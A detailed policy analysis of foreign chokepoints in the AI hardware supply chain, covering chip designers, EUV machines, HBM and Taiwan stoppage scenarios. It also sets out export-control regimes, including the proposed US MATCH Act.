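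The new business may weaken Arm's licensing business, because Arm now competes with the companies that license its designs. Arm warns in its annual report that these companies may turn to other architectures or develop their own. One alternative is RISC-V, a free instruction set that Nvidia already uses for small control processors inside its accelerators. Moving server software to RISC-V would take years, but a dispute with Arm would give large customers a reason to start. American and South Korean competition authorities are also investigating Arm, according to Asianet Newsable's *ARM-QCOM Lawsuit*.

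### Siemens

Siemens, the German engineering group, entered EDA in 2017 by buying Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company. Market researchers usually put its share of the EDA market at about 13%, well below those of Synopsys and Cadence. Lin puts the American share at 96%, which probably includes Siemens's EDA business, since the two shares add up to more than 100%.

Siemens matters most for its Calibre software, which checks a finished layout against the foundry's manufacturing rules. Most designers of advanced chips run it before they order masks. Losing it would not affect chips already in production, because their layouts have passed the check. Designers of new chips could switch to software from Synopsys or Cadence, which TSMC also supports. The switch would probably delay them by some months, and longer if the unfamiliar tool missed an error that spoiled a set of masks.

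In 2025 the United States used its authority over Siemens's electronic design automation (EDA) business. In late May the US Commerce Department told EDA companies, including Siemens, that they needed licences to sell to China. Siemens restricted its Chinese customers' access, although Germany had no such rule, and restored it in early July when the United States dropped the requirement. The German government can put pressure on the parent company in Munich, but Siemens develops much of the software in the United States and could not easily keep selling it against an American order.

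### Taiwanese design companies

A cloud company that wants its own accelerator usually decides on the architecture and hires another company to do much of the remaining work. These custom chips are called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). The American company Broadcom is the largest of these design contractors, and its newest serious rival is Taiwan's MediaTek, which is better known for phone chips.

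Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) explains how MediaTek became a supplier for Google's TPU. Broadcom used to handle nearly everything for the chip, including buying the high-bandwidth memory, which it marked up by 15–20%. For one of its newest TPUs, Google designs the main computing die itself and buys the memory directly, while MediaTek supplies the die that moves data in and out of the package. Google therefore hired MediaTek mainly to cut costs and kept the most valuable part of the design for itself.

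MediaTek's first AI accelerator began shipping in September 2026. The company expects $2.5 billion in revenue from it in the fourth quarter and about $16 billion in 2027, according to UDN's *聯發科AI ASIC 9月出貨 明年營收挑戰160億美元…攜輝達搶攻AI資料中心* (2026). The 2027 figure would be roughly 20% of the market for custom accelerators, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026).

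If MediaTek withdrew, Google would suffer much more than the world's supply of AI compute. Google would need perhaps a year or more to have another company replace MediaTek's die. But TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are full, so other customers would quickly take MediaTek's wafers and use them for Nvidia's accelerators or Broadcom's version of the TPU. As long as fabrication and packaging limit how many accelerators the world can make, losing one designer mostly changes whose chips are made. TrendForce reports that Google will probably keep both Broadcom and MediaTek as suppliers for at least two more generations, which gives it some protection.

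Alchip provides the best evidence of how easily a customer can replace one of these companies. Its revenue fell 39% in 2025, to $992 million, after it failed to win new orders from its biggest customer, according to Taipei Times (2026). That customer, probably Amazon, provided 60% of revenue in 2024 and 18% in 2025, so its spending at Alchip fell from almost $1 billion to about $180 million.

Amazon's break with Alchip hurt Alchip badly but had no visible effect on Amazon's business. Amazon reportedly used the American company Marvell for much of the work on its Trainium 2 chip, which it installed in very large numbers that year. It then returned to Alchip for a 3-nanometre accelerator that entered mass production in May 2026, according to TrendForce's *Alchip Says Key Customer’s AI Chip Enters Mass Production in May* (2026), and bought about $75 million of new Alchip shares.

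TSMC owns part of GUC, the third company, which has reportedly won work on central processors for Google and Meta. GUC's link to TSMC may matter as much as its engineers. Shen says that 3-nanometre capacity is now scarcer than memory and that Alchip depends on a close relationship with TSMC to get that capacity.

Taiwan's government has authority over all three companies. The US government could also stop most of their work, because they use American software and their main customers for AI chips are American cloud companies. Alchip's regional manager told SemiWiki (2026) that North America provided 83% of the company's revenue in the first three quarters of 2025.

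### Israeli teams inside American companies

Some of the most important chip design work outside the United States happens in Israel, but American companies own the designs. Nvidia bought the Israeli company Mellanox for about $7 billion in 2020, and the former Mellanox teams still develop many of the chips that connect accelerators to one another. A rack of 72 Rubin accelerators would be of little use without these chips. Amazon's chip division grew out of Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company that Amazon bought in 2015.

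If the Israeli teams stopped work, factories would keep making current chips, but the next generation would be late. When war began in October 2023, Nvidia had about 3,300 employees in the region, and the army called up a substantial number of them. The company told investors that this had no significant effect on its business in the year to January 2024. Losing the teams completely would be much worse, though Nvidia could move some of the people and hire others.

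Israel's government controls exports of sensitive technology and can call up engineers. But the American parent companies hold the designs, and Israel relies on American weapons, so a deliberate refusal is very unlikely.

### Accelerator designers in South Korea, Japan and Europe

South Korea has the most active group of new accelerator companies. Rebellions and FuriosaAI both sell chips for running trained models, and FuriosaAI reportedly turned down an $800 million offer from Meta in 2025. Rebellions plans to use Arm's new processor in its systems, which would then depend on a British design that TSMC makes in Taiwan. In Japan, Preferred Networks designs accelerators and Fujitsu is developing an Arm-based server processor. Europe has smaller companies, such as Axelera in the Netherlands, which makes chips mainly for devices outside data centres.

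Graphcore, a British company, came closest to challenging Nvidia in chips for training AI models. It raised about $700 million, but its 2022 revenue was only $2.7 million, and SoftBank bought it in 2024. Customers who had written their software for Nvidia's chips had little reason to switch.

The supply of AI compute would hardly change if every chip designer outside the United States and China closed, because TSMC and Samsung would sell the wafers to other customers. The designers' governments could block their exports, but this would give them no leverage over American AI companies. These companies matter more as insurance, since a country with its own designers could still order accelerators if Nvidia were forbidden to supply it. It would also need a foundry willing to make them, and most foundries are subject to American law too.

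### Is design the weakest foreign position?

Customers can do without most of these companies. Amazon replaced Alchip, Google has two suppliers for its TPU, and the smaller accelerator designers have few customers they could pressure. Siemens has a strong product for one step of chip design, but its two American rivals sell substitutes, and the U.S. government has stronger legal control over it.

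Arm is the best counterexample. Its position is stronger than Japan's in silicon wafers, which have good substitutes, because replacing Arm means finding enough x86 processors or moving software to a new instruction set. Shen thinks the market for custom central processors is harder to enter than the one for custom accelerators, which suggests that Arm's customers could not easily find a new supplier of cores. However, a cutoff by Arm would take longer to have an effect. A wafer maker can stop the next delivery, while an Arm licensee can keep making chips from the designs it has licensed and argue in court. Britain could therefore use Arm to hold back later generations of processors, but could do little with it in a crisis lasting a few months.

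The verdict could change if cloud companies moved much more of their work from Nvidia's accelerators to their own. CUDA would then matter less, and more of the world's AI compute would rely on the work of Arm and Taiwan's design companies. Counterpoint expects MediaTek's accelerator shipments to grow from about 400,000 in 2026 to nearly 5 million in 2028, or 26% of all custom accelerators. It also expects Arm-based processors to take 90% of the market for central processors in servers with custom accelerators by 2029.

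The forecasts for MediaTek are uncertain. It planned to mass-produce its second accelerator by the end of 2027, but mass production will now start in the first quarter of 2028. Counterpoint also warns that the chip may depend on an Intel packaging method that is still unproven for it.

Even if the forecasts are right, higher volume would not make MediaTek hard to replace. Google has already taken the computing die and the memory purchases from Broadcom, and could take over more of MediaTek's work as its own engineers gain experience. The evidence that these firms had become a chokepoint would be much stronger if a cloud company relied on a single Taiwanese firm for its whole computing die.

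## How soon a stoppage would cut AI compute

As with Arm's licences, a stoppage in shipments of physical goods ends the flow of new capacity but leaves the existing stock. Accelerators already in data centres keep working, and the machines that made them keep working for a while.

In January 2026 the world's installed accelerators had the computing power of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s, a model from 2022, and drew over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that this stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old. The computing power that chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

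If that growth continued through 2027 and every shipment stopped on 1 January, the world would end the year with about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had. A three-month halt followed by a full recovery would leave it about 10% short. Nobody would lose the compute they already had, but companies that had planned on more would fall far short of their targets.

### One gigawatt of AI data centres

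In the early 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel, who runs the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, traced a gigawatt of Rubin accelerators back to the machines that make them. The table follows his steps and adds an estimate of the number of accelerators.

| Needed for one gigawatt | Working | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1 million kW ÷ 3.3 kW each | about 300,000 | Calculated from press estimates of rack power |
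| Processor wafers | 55,000 at 3 nm + 6,000 at 5 nm | 61,000 | Patel's estimate |
| Memory wafers | HBM and ordinary memory | 170,000 | Patel's estimate |
| EUV exposures | 55,000 × 20, plus about 0.9 million for the other wafers | 2 million | Patel's estimate |
| Exposures per EUV machine per year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% | 590,000 | Calculated from Patel's estimates |
| EUV machine-years | 2 million ÷ 590,000 | 3.4 | Calculated; Patel rounds it to 3.5 |

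Every result in the table is an estimate. The first assumes that a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators draws about 200 kilowatts and that cooling and power losses add a fifth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts, which works out to a lower count of about 220,000 chips per gigawatt.

Patel's number of 3-nanometre wafers looks high. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip component use puts yields for advanced dies at 50–85%. At those yields, the 600,000 dies in 300,000 accelerators would need 11,000 to 19,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis notes that the central processors and network switches in the racks also use 3-nanometre silicon, but they would need at least 36,000 wafers to make up the difference. Patel may be assuming more accelerators per gigawatt or worse yields. If the true total were 30,000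 wafers, a gigawatt would need about 2.5 EUV machines instead of 3.4.

The memory figure is easier to reconcile. Each Rubin accelerator uses 96 memory dies in its HBM, and about 520 of these 11 by 11 millimetre dies fit on a wafer. At that rate, 300,000 accelerators would need 55,000 wafers if nothing failed. The central processors need 2.6 times as many gigabytes of ordinary memory as the accelerators need of HBM, but ordinary memory takes about a third as much wafer area per gigabyte. That would leave about 90,000 wafers of Patel's total for HBM, which implies that 60% of the HBM dies end up in working stacks.

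The speed of the EUV machines matters most for the last line. If they ran all year at half the rated speed of ASML's newest standard model, a gigawatt would need about two machines. Frederick Chen, in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, inferred from one memory maker's orders that its machines process less than about 50 wafers an hour. If every exposure ran that slowly and the machines worked 80% of the time, a gigawatt would need nearly six. A range of two to six machine-years is therefore a better estimate than 3.5.

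Even six machines would cost less than €1.5 billion at ASML's average price, while Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion. The machines also make another gigawatt's worth of chips the following year. By his figures, TSMC's 3-nanometre lines produce 55,000 wafers in about ten days, so each ten days without those lines could prevent the production of up to a gigawatt's worth of chips.

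### Production time and inventories

A stoppage would affect customers only after the goods already on their way run out. Epoch assumes that TSMC finishes a processor wafer about 10 weeks (range 8 to 14) before the finished accelerator is sold. Packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale. A 3-nanometre wafer spends roughly three months in the fab before it is finished.

Nvidia also holds stocks of chips, though they are smaller than its balance sheet suggests. In January 2026 it had $21.4 billion of inventory at manufacturing cost, including $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch attributes 70–80% of the total to accelerators. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 finished H200s that it hoped to sell to China, and Epoch values them at $2.45 billion.

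Nvidia held about $4.8 billion of finished accelerators, excluding H200s. It was using around $1 billion of components a week at the end of 2025, so this stock equaled less than five weeks of production. Epoch assumes that HBM makes up about half of the raw materials for accelerators, which would be enough HBM for two to three weeks. These stocks date from before Rubin went on sale, and Nvidia's sales have since grown a great deal, so similar stocks would now run out sooner.

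Data centres would keep growing for a few weeks after shipments ended. Cloud companies took about a month to bring Vera Rubin systems into use, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

### Four stoppages compared

A halt in ASML's deliveries of new EUV machines would take the longest to reduce the supply of AI accelerators. ASML takes each machine apart for shipping, then rebuilds and tests it at the customer's fab, which takes many months. Chips then need time in the fab and in packaging, so the first missing accelerators would be those due about a year after the last delivery. Patel estimates that chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. A year without the 70 or so that ASML now sells annually would leave them with about a fifth less capacity than planned, or somewhat more because newer machines are faster.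 The shortfall would grow each year that deliveries remained halted.

Stopping the servicing of installed machines would be more dangerous than stopping deliveries of new ones, because it threatens the whole fleet. If a lack of parts idled only a quarter of the installed EUV machines, chipmakers would lose about as much capacity as in a year without deliveries. EUV machines would probably start to falter within months because they consume specialised parts. A reasonable guess is that accelerator shipments would fall after six months to a year, but this depends on how many spare parts the fabs keep.

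A halt in Taiwan would cut AI compute soonest. A blockade would trap processor wafers, half-finished packages and finished accelerators on the island, leaving customers only the goods already abroad. Shipments would fall within about five weeks. If an earthquake stopped the fabs but spared the packaging plants, customers would have about ten more weeks of supply. TSMC's Arizona fab would help little at first because its wafers are still flown to Taiwan for packaging, though Amkor's plants in South Korea might take some of them.

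A stoppage of HBM from South Korea would cut AI compute sooner than some other stoppages but later than others, and would leave Micron as the only large HBM supplier. Nvidia could keep packaging accelerators for two or three weeks from its own stock of memory, and accelerators already in packaging would take another eight weeks to reach customers. Including the stock of finished accelerators, shipments might continue at their usual rate for two and a half to four months.

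Designers could equip more accelerators with Micron's memory by putting less on each one. Nvidia's B300 and Rubin each have 288 gigabytes, while the H100 had 80, so at the H100's level the same memory could equip 3.6 times as many chips. Those chips would be far less useful for large models, and Nvidia would have to redesign them first.

| Stoppage | Time before fewer accelerators ship | Loss once it is felt | Time to build replacements |
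|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | About a year | About a fifth of planned capacity after a year's lost deliveries, then more | Many years; there is no second seller |
| Servicing of EUV machines | Perhaps 6–12 months | Could reach most of the installed fleet | Years for coated mirrors and other single-source parts |
| Taiwan's wafers and packaging | 0–5 weeks | Nearly all accelerators | 2–5 years |
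| South Korean HBM | 2½–4 months | About four-fifths of HBM | 1½–2 years to approve a supplier, longer to match the volume |

The losses also depend on whether AI companies could take supplies from other industries. Epoch estimates that the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, and 97% in the last quarter. These chips used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity but only around 10% of its advanced processor wafers. TSMC could therefore make up for some missing EUV capacity by selling AI companies the wafers that phone makers now buy, but almost no HBM goes to other uses that could be cut.

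Patel thinks little capacity is left to shift from phones and PCs to AI chips. He and Epoch disagree partly because Epoch's figures are for 2025, and Nvidia, Google and Amazon have been moving their accelerators to 3-nanometre processes since then. Epoch also leaves out the central processors and switches that AI data centres need. Apple still takes most of TSMC's 2-nanometre output this year, according to Patel, but designing AI chips for those lines takes more than a year. Reallocation would help much more with a slow loss of EUV capacity than with a sudden one.

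### Estimates of a Taiwan disruption

Patel gives the largest published estimate of how much AI compute a stoppage would cut. He expects the world to add hundreds of gigawatts of AI compute a year by the end of the decade, and thinks that without Taiwan it would add perhaps 10 to 20 gigawatts a year, from Intel and Samsung. He assumes the fabs in Taiwan are lost, even if TSMC's engineers escape. Engineers could rebuild the capacity elsewhere, but slowly, partly because chipmaking machines contain Taiwanese chips.

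The comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because his forecast without a war is so high. He reaches about 200 gigawatts a year by assuming that there will be 700 EUV machines in 2030 and that all of them will be used for AI, though he admits that not all will be. His fallback of 10 to 20 gigawatts also assumes that Intel and Samsung can make large AI chips well. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the two companies and the memory makers would need to dedicate 35 to 70 EUV machines to AI. The fallback would be much smaller in 2027, before either company has proved that it can make large accelerators well.

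TechInsights' *EUV's Geopolitical Horizons* calls TSMC's importance as a chokepoint "unmatched at the wafer link", but does not estimate the loss from a stoppage. Economists usually measure the damage to the whole economy. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output, and a blockade about half as much. These estimates are a poor guide to the loss of compute because they include the effects of disrupted shipping, sanctions and falling markets as well as lost chips.

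In October 2026, Epoch AI modelled a shock to Taiwan's chip supply in *Geopolitics of AI* by tracing chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Epoch AI found that China was 2.7 times as exposed as the United States across chips of every kind. For AI accelerators alone, most of which go to American companies, the United States is more exposed.

### Who would run short first

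Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026, so they would lose the most chips in a stoppage.

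Suppliers favour large customers with long contracts, so those customers would not necessarily be the first to run short. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly through multiyear memory deals. If HBM became scarce, those contracts would give Nvidia a better claim to the remaining supply than a small chip designer would have. But they would help little if a government banned exports or a blockade stopped shipments.

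Buyers in China would probably lose supply early. In 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from the H200, which it was making for China, to Vera Rubin for American customers, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Small cloud companies and buyers in countries with few long-term orders would be next, possibly including firms in the supplying countries.

A shortage would raise the rents AI developers pay for accelerators. Patel reports that some had agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour for an H100 for two or three years, although owning and running one costs about $1.40 an hour. OpenAI had secured most of its compute on five-year contracts, while Anthropic had bought more cautiously and had to look for capacity at short notice. In a stoppage, a developer with contracts for installed accelerators could keep serving its customers, but one that depended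 on chips not yet made would have to outbid others for old ones. The owners of existing data centres would profit.

### The cost to the country that stops supply

Taiwan could cut this year's compute fastest, but its own economy would also suffer the most. TSMC's expected 2026 revenue equals nearly a fifth of Taiwan's GDP, though revenue overstates a company's contribution to GDP because some of it pays for imported machines and materials. Maremonti puts TSMC's share of GDP above 20%, which is too high for 2024, when its total sales were only about $90 billion. Still, no other supplying country depends so heavily on one exporter.

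The direct cost to South Korea would be much smaller. By Bernstein's estimates, Samsung's and SK Hynix's third-quarter HBM revenue was roughly 3–4% of the country's GDP for that quarter. The companies could recover part of this revenue by moving wafers to ordinary memory. But refusing to sell HBM would anger the customers whose deposits help pay for the companies' new fabs.

A stoppage would cost the Netherlands the least, since ASML's EUV sales in the third quarter were a little over 1% of Dutch GDP for the quarter. A Dutch government could afford to halt deliveries for longer than Taiwan could afford to halt chips. But American AI companies would receive fewer accelerators only after about a year, which would give the US government time to retaliate, while the damage to ASML's reputation with its customers would start immediately.

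## Which government can stop a sale

The Dutch government can halt ASML's deliveries by refusing the company export licences. The US government claims the power to stop some of the same sales, and in 2023 it used that power on a class of scanner that the Dutch had chosen not to restrict. Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms also have to follow both their own governments' rules and American ones.

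### How American law reaches a machine built in Veldhoven

The NXT:1980i is a DUV immersion scanner that ASML builds in the Netherlands and has sold to many Chinese chipmakers. American law can apply to it in two ways.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product may need an American licence if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25% for sales to China and 10% for countries such as Iran. For sales to China, only parts that would themselves need a licence to go there count. If a €70 million scanner contained €10 million of such parts (illustrative figures), the share would be 14% and ASML would need no American licence under this rule. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* confuses this rule with the unrelated de minimis rule for low-value parcels in American customs law.

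In October 2023 the US Commerce Department cut the US-content threshold for its export controls to zero for scanners in the class of ASML's NXT:1980i when the buyer makes advanced chips. But it exempted exports from any country that put the same scanner on its own control list. The Dutch government did so in September 2024, and ASML went back to applying to The Hague for export licenses.

The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made. The Commerce Department extended it to chipmaking equipment in December 2024. For the NXT:1980i, a lawyer would ask four questions:

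1. Is the machine in a listed category? Immersion scanners of this quality are.
2. Did American technology, software or equipment help to make it, or any chip inside it? Nearly every chip comes from a fab with American tools, so any modern scanner meets this condition.
3. Is it going to China or another listed destination?
4. Is the exporting country exempt? The Netherlands, Japan, Germany and 30 others are. South Korea and Taiwan are not.

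The scanner is exempt from the rule only because of the last answer. The Commerce Department wrote the exemption into a regulation, so the department could remove it without asking Congress or the Dutch government.

ASML would have strong reasons to obey even if no Dutch court recognised the American claim. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists the possible penalties as fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. ASML has factories, staff and customers in the United States, and it makes lasers in San Diego for its DUV machines.

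The US government has also restricted what Americans may do abroad. In October 2022 it barred US citizens and residents from helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later the government exempted Americans who work for companies based in allied countries.

### Overlay and the Dutch measures

The Dutch restrictions began with EUV scanners. These were already on a list agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The EU copies that list into its own law, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export an EUV scanner. A Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, had ordered one in 2018. ASML's licence expired in 2019 and the Dutch government did not renew it. Blocking EUV sales to China required no new law, so a later government could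 start granting licences without repealing one.

Governments chose overlay to distinguish the best DUV machines, which they wanted to restrict, from the rest. Overlay measures how accurately a machine places a new pattern on top of one already on the wafer. The legal definition covers the error when the same machine prints both patterns using the same wafer holder. Resolution could not distinguish the best machines because all immersion scanners use the same light and have the same maximum aperture.

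Overlay matters most in multiple patterning. For example, two exposures might print alternate lines of a layer that needs 20-nanometre lines with 20-nanometre gaps. If the second exposure is off by 1.6 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 21.6 and 18.4 nanometres. Errors also build up when each exposure aligns to the one before it. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four errors of 1.6 nanometres give about 3.2 nanometres, and four of 2.4 give 4.8, almost a quarter of the intended gap.

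The first Dutch regulation on DUV machines took effect on 1 September 2023 and required a licence for immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, as well as for some deposition tools. ASML lists the NXT:2000i at 1.4 nanometres and the NXT:1980i at 1.6, so the limit fell between two machines of similar accuracy, which differ by about 0.4 nanometres over four exposures. The US rule of October 2023 covered the machines just above the Dutch limit, up to 2.4 nanometres, and the Dutch adopted the same upper limit on 7 September 2024.

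| Period | Dutch licence for an NXT:1980i bound for an advanced Chinese fab | American licence |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Not needed | Not normally needed |
| 17 November 2023 to 6 September 2024 | Not needed | Needed |
| Since 7 September 2024 | Needed | Not normally needed, because the Dutch control it |
| If the MATCH Act passes as introduced | Needed, and the Dutch must refuse it | Needed, and refused, if the Dutch do not comply |

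The Dutch requirement is broader than the American one was because it covers exports to every buyer outside the EU. But Dutch officials can grant the licence, and ASML still sells these machines to Chinese makers of ordinary chips. In April 2025 the Dutch government added some measuring and inspection equipment to its list.

According to ChinaTalk, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, including models the companies can no longer sell there. The United States bars its toolmakers from this work. This is the main gap the MATCH Act's sponsors want to close.

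### National licences within the EU

The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports sets a common list of controlled goods, but national authorities decide whether to license each export. A member state can also control goods that are not on the list for reasons of public security, as the Dutch did with DUV scanners. Other members can choose to apply the Dutch list to exports from their own territory. The European Commission cannot grant ASML a licence or overrule a Dutch refusal.

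In November 2025 the EU added several kinds of chipmaking equipment to its common control list. Wassenaar's members had been unable to agree on these additions because any member, including Russia, can block a change. Controls are now more alike across the EU, but national governments still decide on each sale.

Germany has less legal power over ASML than its technical importance to the company suggests. Goods normally move freely within the EU, so Zeiss needs no export licence to send mirrors from Germany to the Netherlands. To stop those deliveries, Berlin would have to invoke a public security exception, and an EU court could review that decision. The Dutch government can refuse an export licence for the finished machine under ordinary rules.

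The Dutch government told POLITICO that the MATCH Act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten also raised the issue in Washington, IO+ reports.

The EU has a law that forbids European companies from obeying a list of foreign laws, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to the list, though member states or the European Parliament could object. ASML would then be worse off, because it would have to break either European or American law.

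### Japan

Japan's trade ministry added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in 2023, effective 23 July. Eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The list includes Tokyo Electron's tracks for EUV resist and Lasertec's machines for inspecting EUV masks, two of Japan's strongest products.

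Japan's export control list for chipmaking equipment names no target country. Exporters can use a simplified licence for 42 countries and regions, but must apply for a licence for each sale elsewhere, including to China. The list is still in force, and Japan has since added other chip technologies. Japan is exempt from the American direct product rule for equipment, so the Japanese government normally decides whether a sale can go ahead.

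### Taiwan

Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic goods. In June 2025 its trade authority added 601 organisations from several countries, including Huawei and SMIC, to the list of buyers for which exporters need a permit. This had little immediate effect on TSMC's advanced production, because Washington had applied a direct product rule to Huawei in 2020 and TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei that September. Taiwan's list matters more for smaller suppliers of materials, parts and services, and it would let Taipei block sales itself if Washington relaxed its rules.

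Taiwan also controls technology leaving the island. In 2023 the government declared 22 technologies critical to national security, including chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below. A person who steals one for a foreign power can face up to 12 years in prison. In November 2025 officials described a stricter policy for TSMC's foreign fabs, under which they can use only processes at least two generations behind Taiwan's newest. The previous policy required a gap of one generation.

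The effect depends on how officials count generations. TSMC plans to start making 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028. If officials count the 1.6-nanometre process due before then as a generation, 2-nanometre production in Arizona could start that year. Otherwise, Arizona would have to wait for a later process in Taiwan or get an exception from the government.

### American permission for South Korean plants in China

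Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi, and both plants need American tools. The US export controls of October 2022 would have cut off both plants, along with Chinese-owned fabs, from those tools. The US government gave the companies a one-year reprieve and, in October 2023, named the plants "validated end-users", which let them receive approved tools without a licence for each shipment.

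The Commerce Department withdrew that status in an August 2025 notice, effective 31 December. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or technology upgrades. Press reports at the end of the year said Washington had approved shipments for 2026. The companies therefore need new approvals for 2027. The Wuxi plant makes around 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM by the usual estimates, so Washington can now threaten a large part of the company's output every year.

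The United States can also stop South Korean companies from selling HBM to China. Since the end of 2024 it has required a licence for memory stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack that delivers a terabyte a second from about 120 square millimetres is at roughly four times that limit. South Korea is not exempt from the direct product rule that applies, so Seoul's approval would not protect Samsung from American penalties.

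### What the MATCH Act would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* on 2 April 2026. Senator Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, introduced the Senate version on 13 April. Both bills have Democratic co-sponsors.

Both bills would ban sales of certain equipment to nearly all of China. The bans would cover at least all DUV immersion scanners, and the House bill would apply regardless of the scanners' overlay, removing the 2.4-nanometre limit. Both bills also list tools for cobalt deposition, cryogenic etching and making the vertical connections in HBM. According to Tom's Hardware, the sponsors dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools from a revised draft of 16 April, though existing American rules already restrict them for advanced fabs.

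Officials would have to add any other tool that China could not make in comparable quality and volume when the act became law. The test uses that date, so a later Chinese breakthrough would not by itself free foreign companies to sell competing tools.

A second set of controls applies to Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and every Chinese maker of chip equipment. It also covers their subsidiaries and their partners in joint ventures or research agreements. These companies' facilities could not receive any product that American law can reach, which could include ordinary equipment. The House bill also covers any plant that one of these companies has ever owned, so selling a fab would not remove the controls on it.

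Both bills exempt existing plants in China from the countrywide ban if their owners are based elsewhere. Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants qualify, but new plants would not. The two companies would still need their yearly American approvals, because the Commerce Department would keep its existing powers.

Servicing includes repairs, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and maintenance advice. As introduced, both bills required officials to refuse permission for it, but negotiators later softened this requirement. ChinaTalk finds it unclear whether laser makers such as ASML's Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton could keep sending replacements if ASML were barred from servicing the machines. For the named companies, the introduced texts look fairly clear, since they cover exports of every item subject to American law, including lasers for scanners.

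#### Deadlines

Some accounts give allies 150 days and others eight months. Both bills as introduced have the same clock, and the difference comes from a possible extension:

- Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State departments must list the equipment and facilities covered.
- Within 90 days, they must brief Congress on talks with allies.
- Within 150 days, they must tighten the rules for American companies and report whether each ally has matched them.
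- They may extend the deadline for allies once, by up to 90 days. The defence and energy secretaries must agree, and an ally must already be taking concrete steps.

With the extension, allies would have up to 240 days, which matches the eight months reported in *The Economist*'s article in the Hindustan Times. If the act became law on 20 December 2026, the deadline would be 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the extension.

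If the Netherlands had not complied by then, Washington would claim authority over exports of the equipment from the Netherlands. It could restrict the machines or the use of essential American parts. Restricting parts would require no claim over Dutch products, because Washington could forbid Cymer to supply lasers for scanners bound for China. But ASML might be able to use Gigaphoton's lasers for some machines, so Washington would probably also need Japan's help. If the Dutch later adopted equivalent controls, Washington could withdraw its own, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the Dutch had weakened theirs.

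#### Differences between the two bills

| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to American controls | Officials cannot certify that all allies have matched | Officials certify that an ally has not matched, that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm US security |
| Chinese production that would exempt a tool | "High volume", undefined | Enough for 75% of demand in China and the other countries covered, with comparable quality |
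| American content that brings in a foreign product | Any controlled content | Any content |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The differences between the House and Senate bills look more important than ChinaTalk suggests when it calls them identical in substance and says they would make the controls almost permanent. Under the Senate bill, an administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch could argue that diplomacy had not yet failed. The House bill gives it less room to do so, but the whole act would lapse after five years unless Congress voted to renew it.

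#### Progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a rewritten text of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026) and approved it on 22 April by 36 votes to 8 (wtfvote.us, *MATCH Act*). Baumgartner also proposed adding the act to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The House passed its defence bill in July, while the Senate's version was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

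The act was not yet law when Eastland reported on 4 December that it would go into the final defence bill. Congress had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill before the president could sign it. Eastland's sources said the changes were minimal but did not say whether the five-year expiry or the Senate's conditions had survived.

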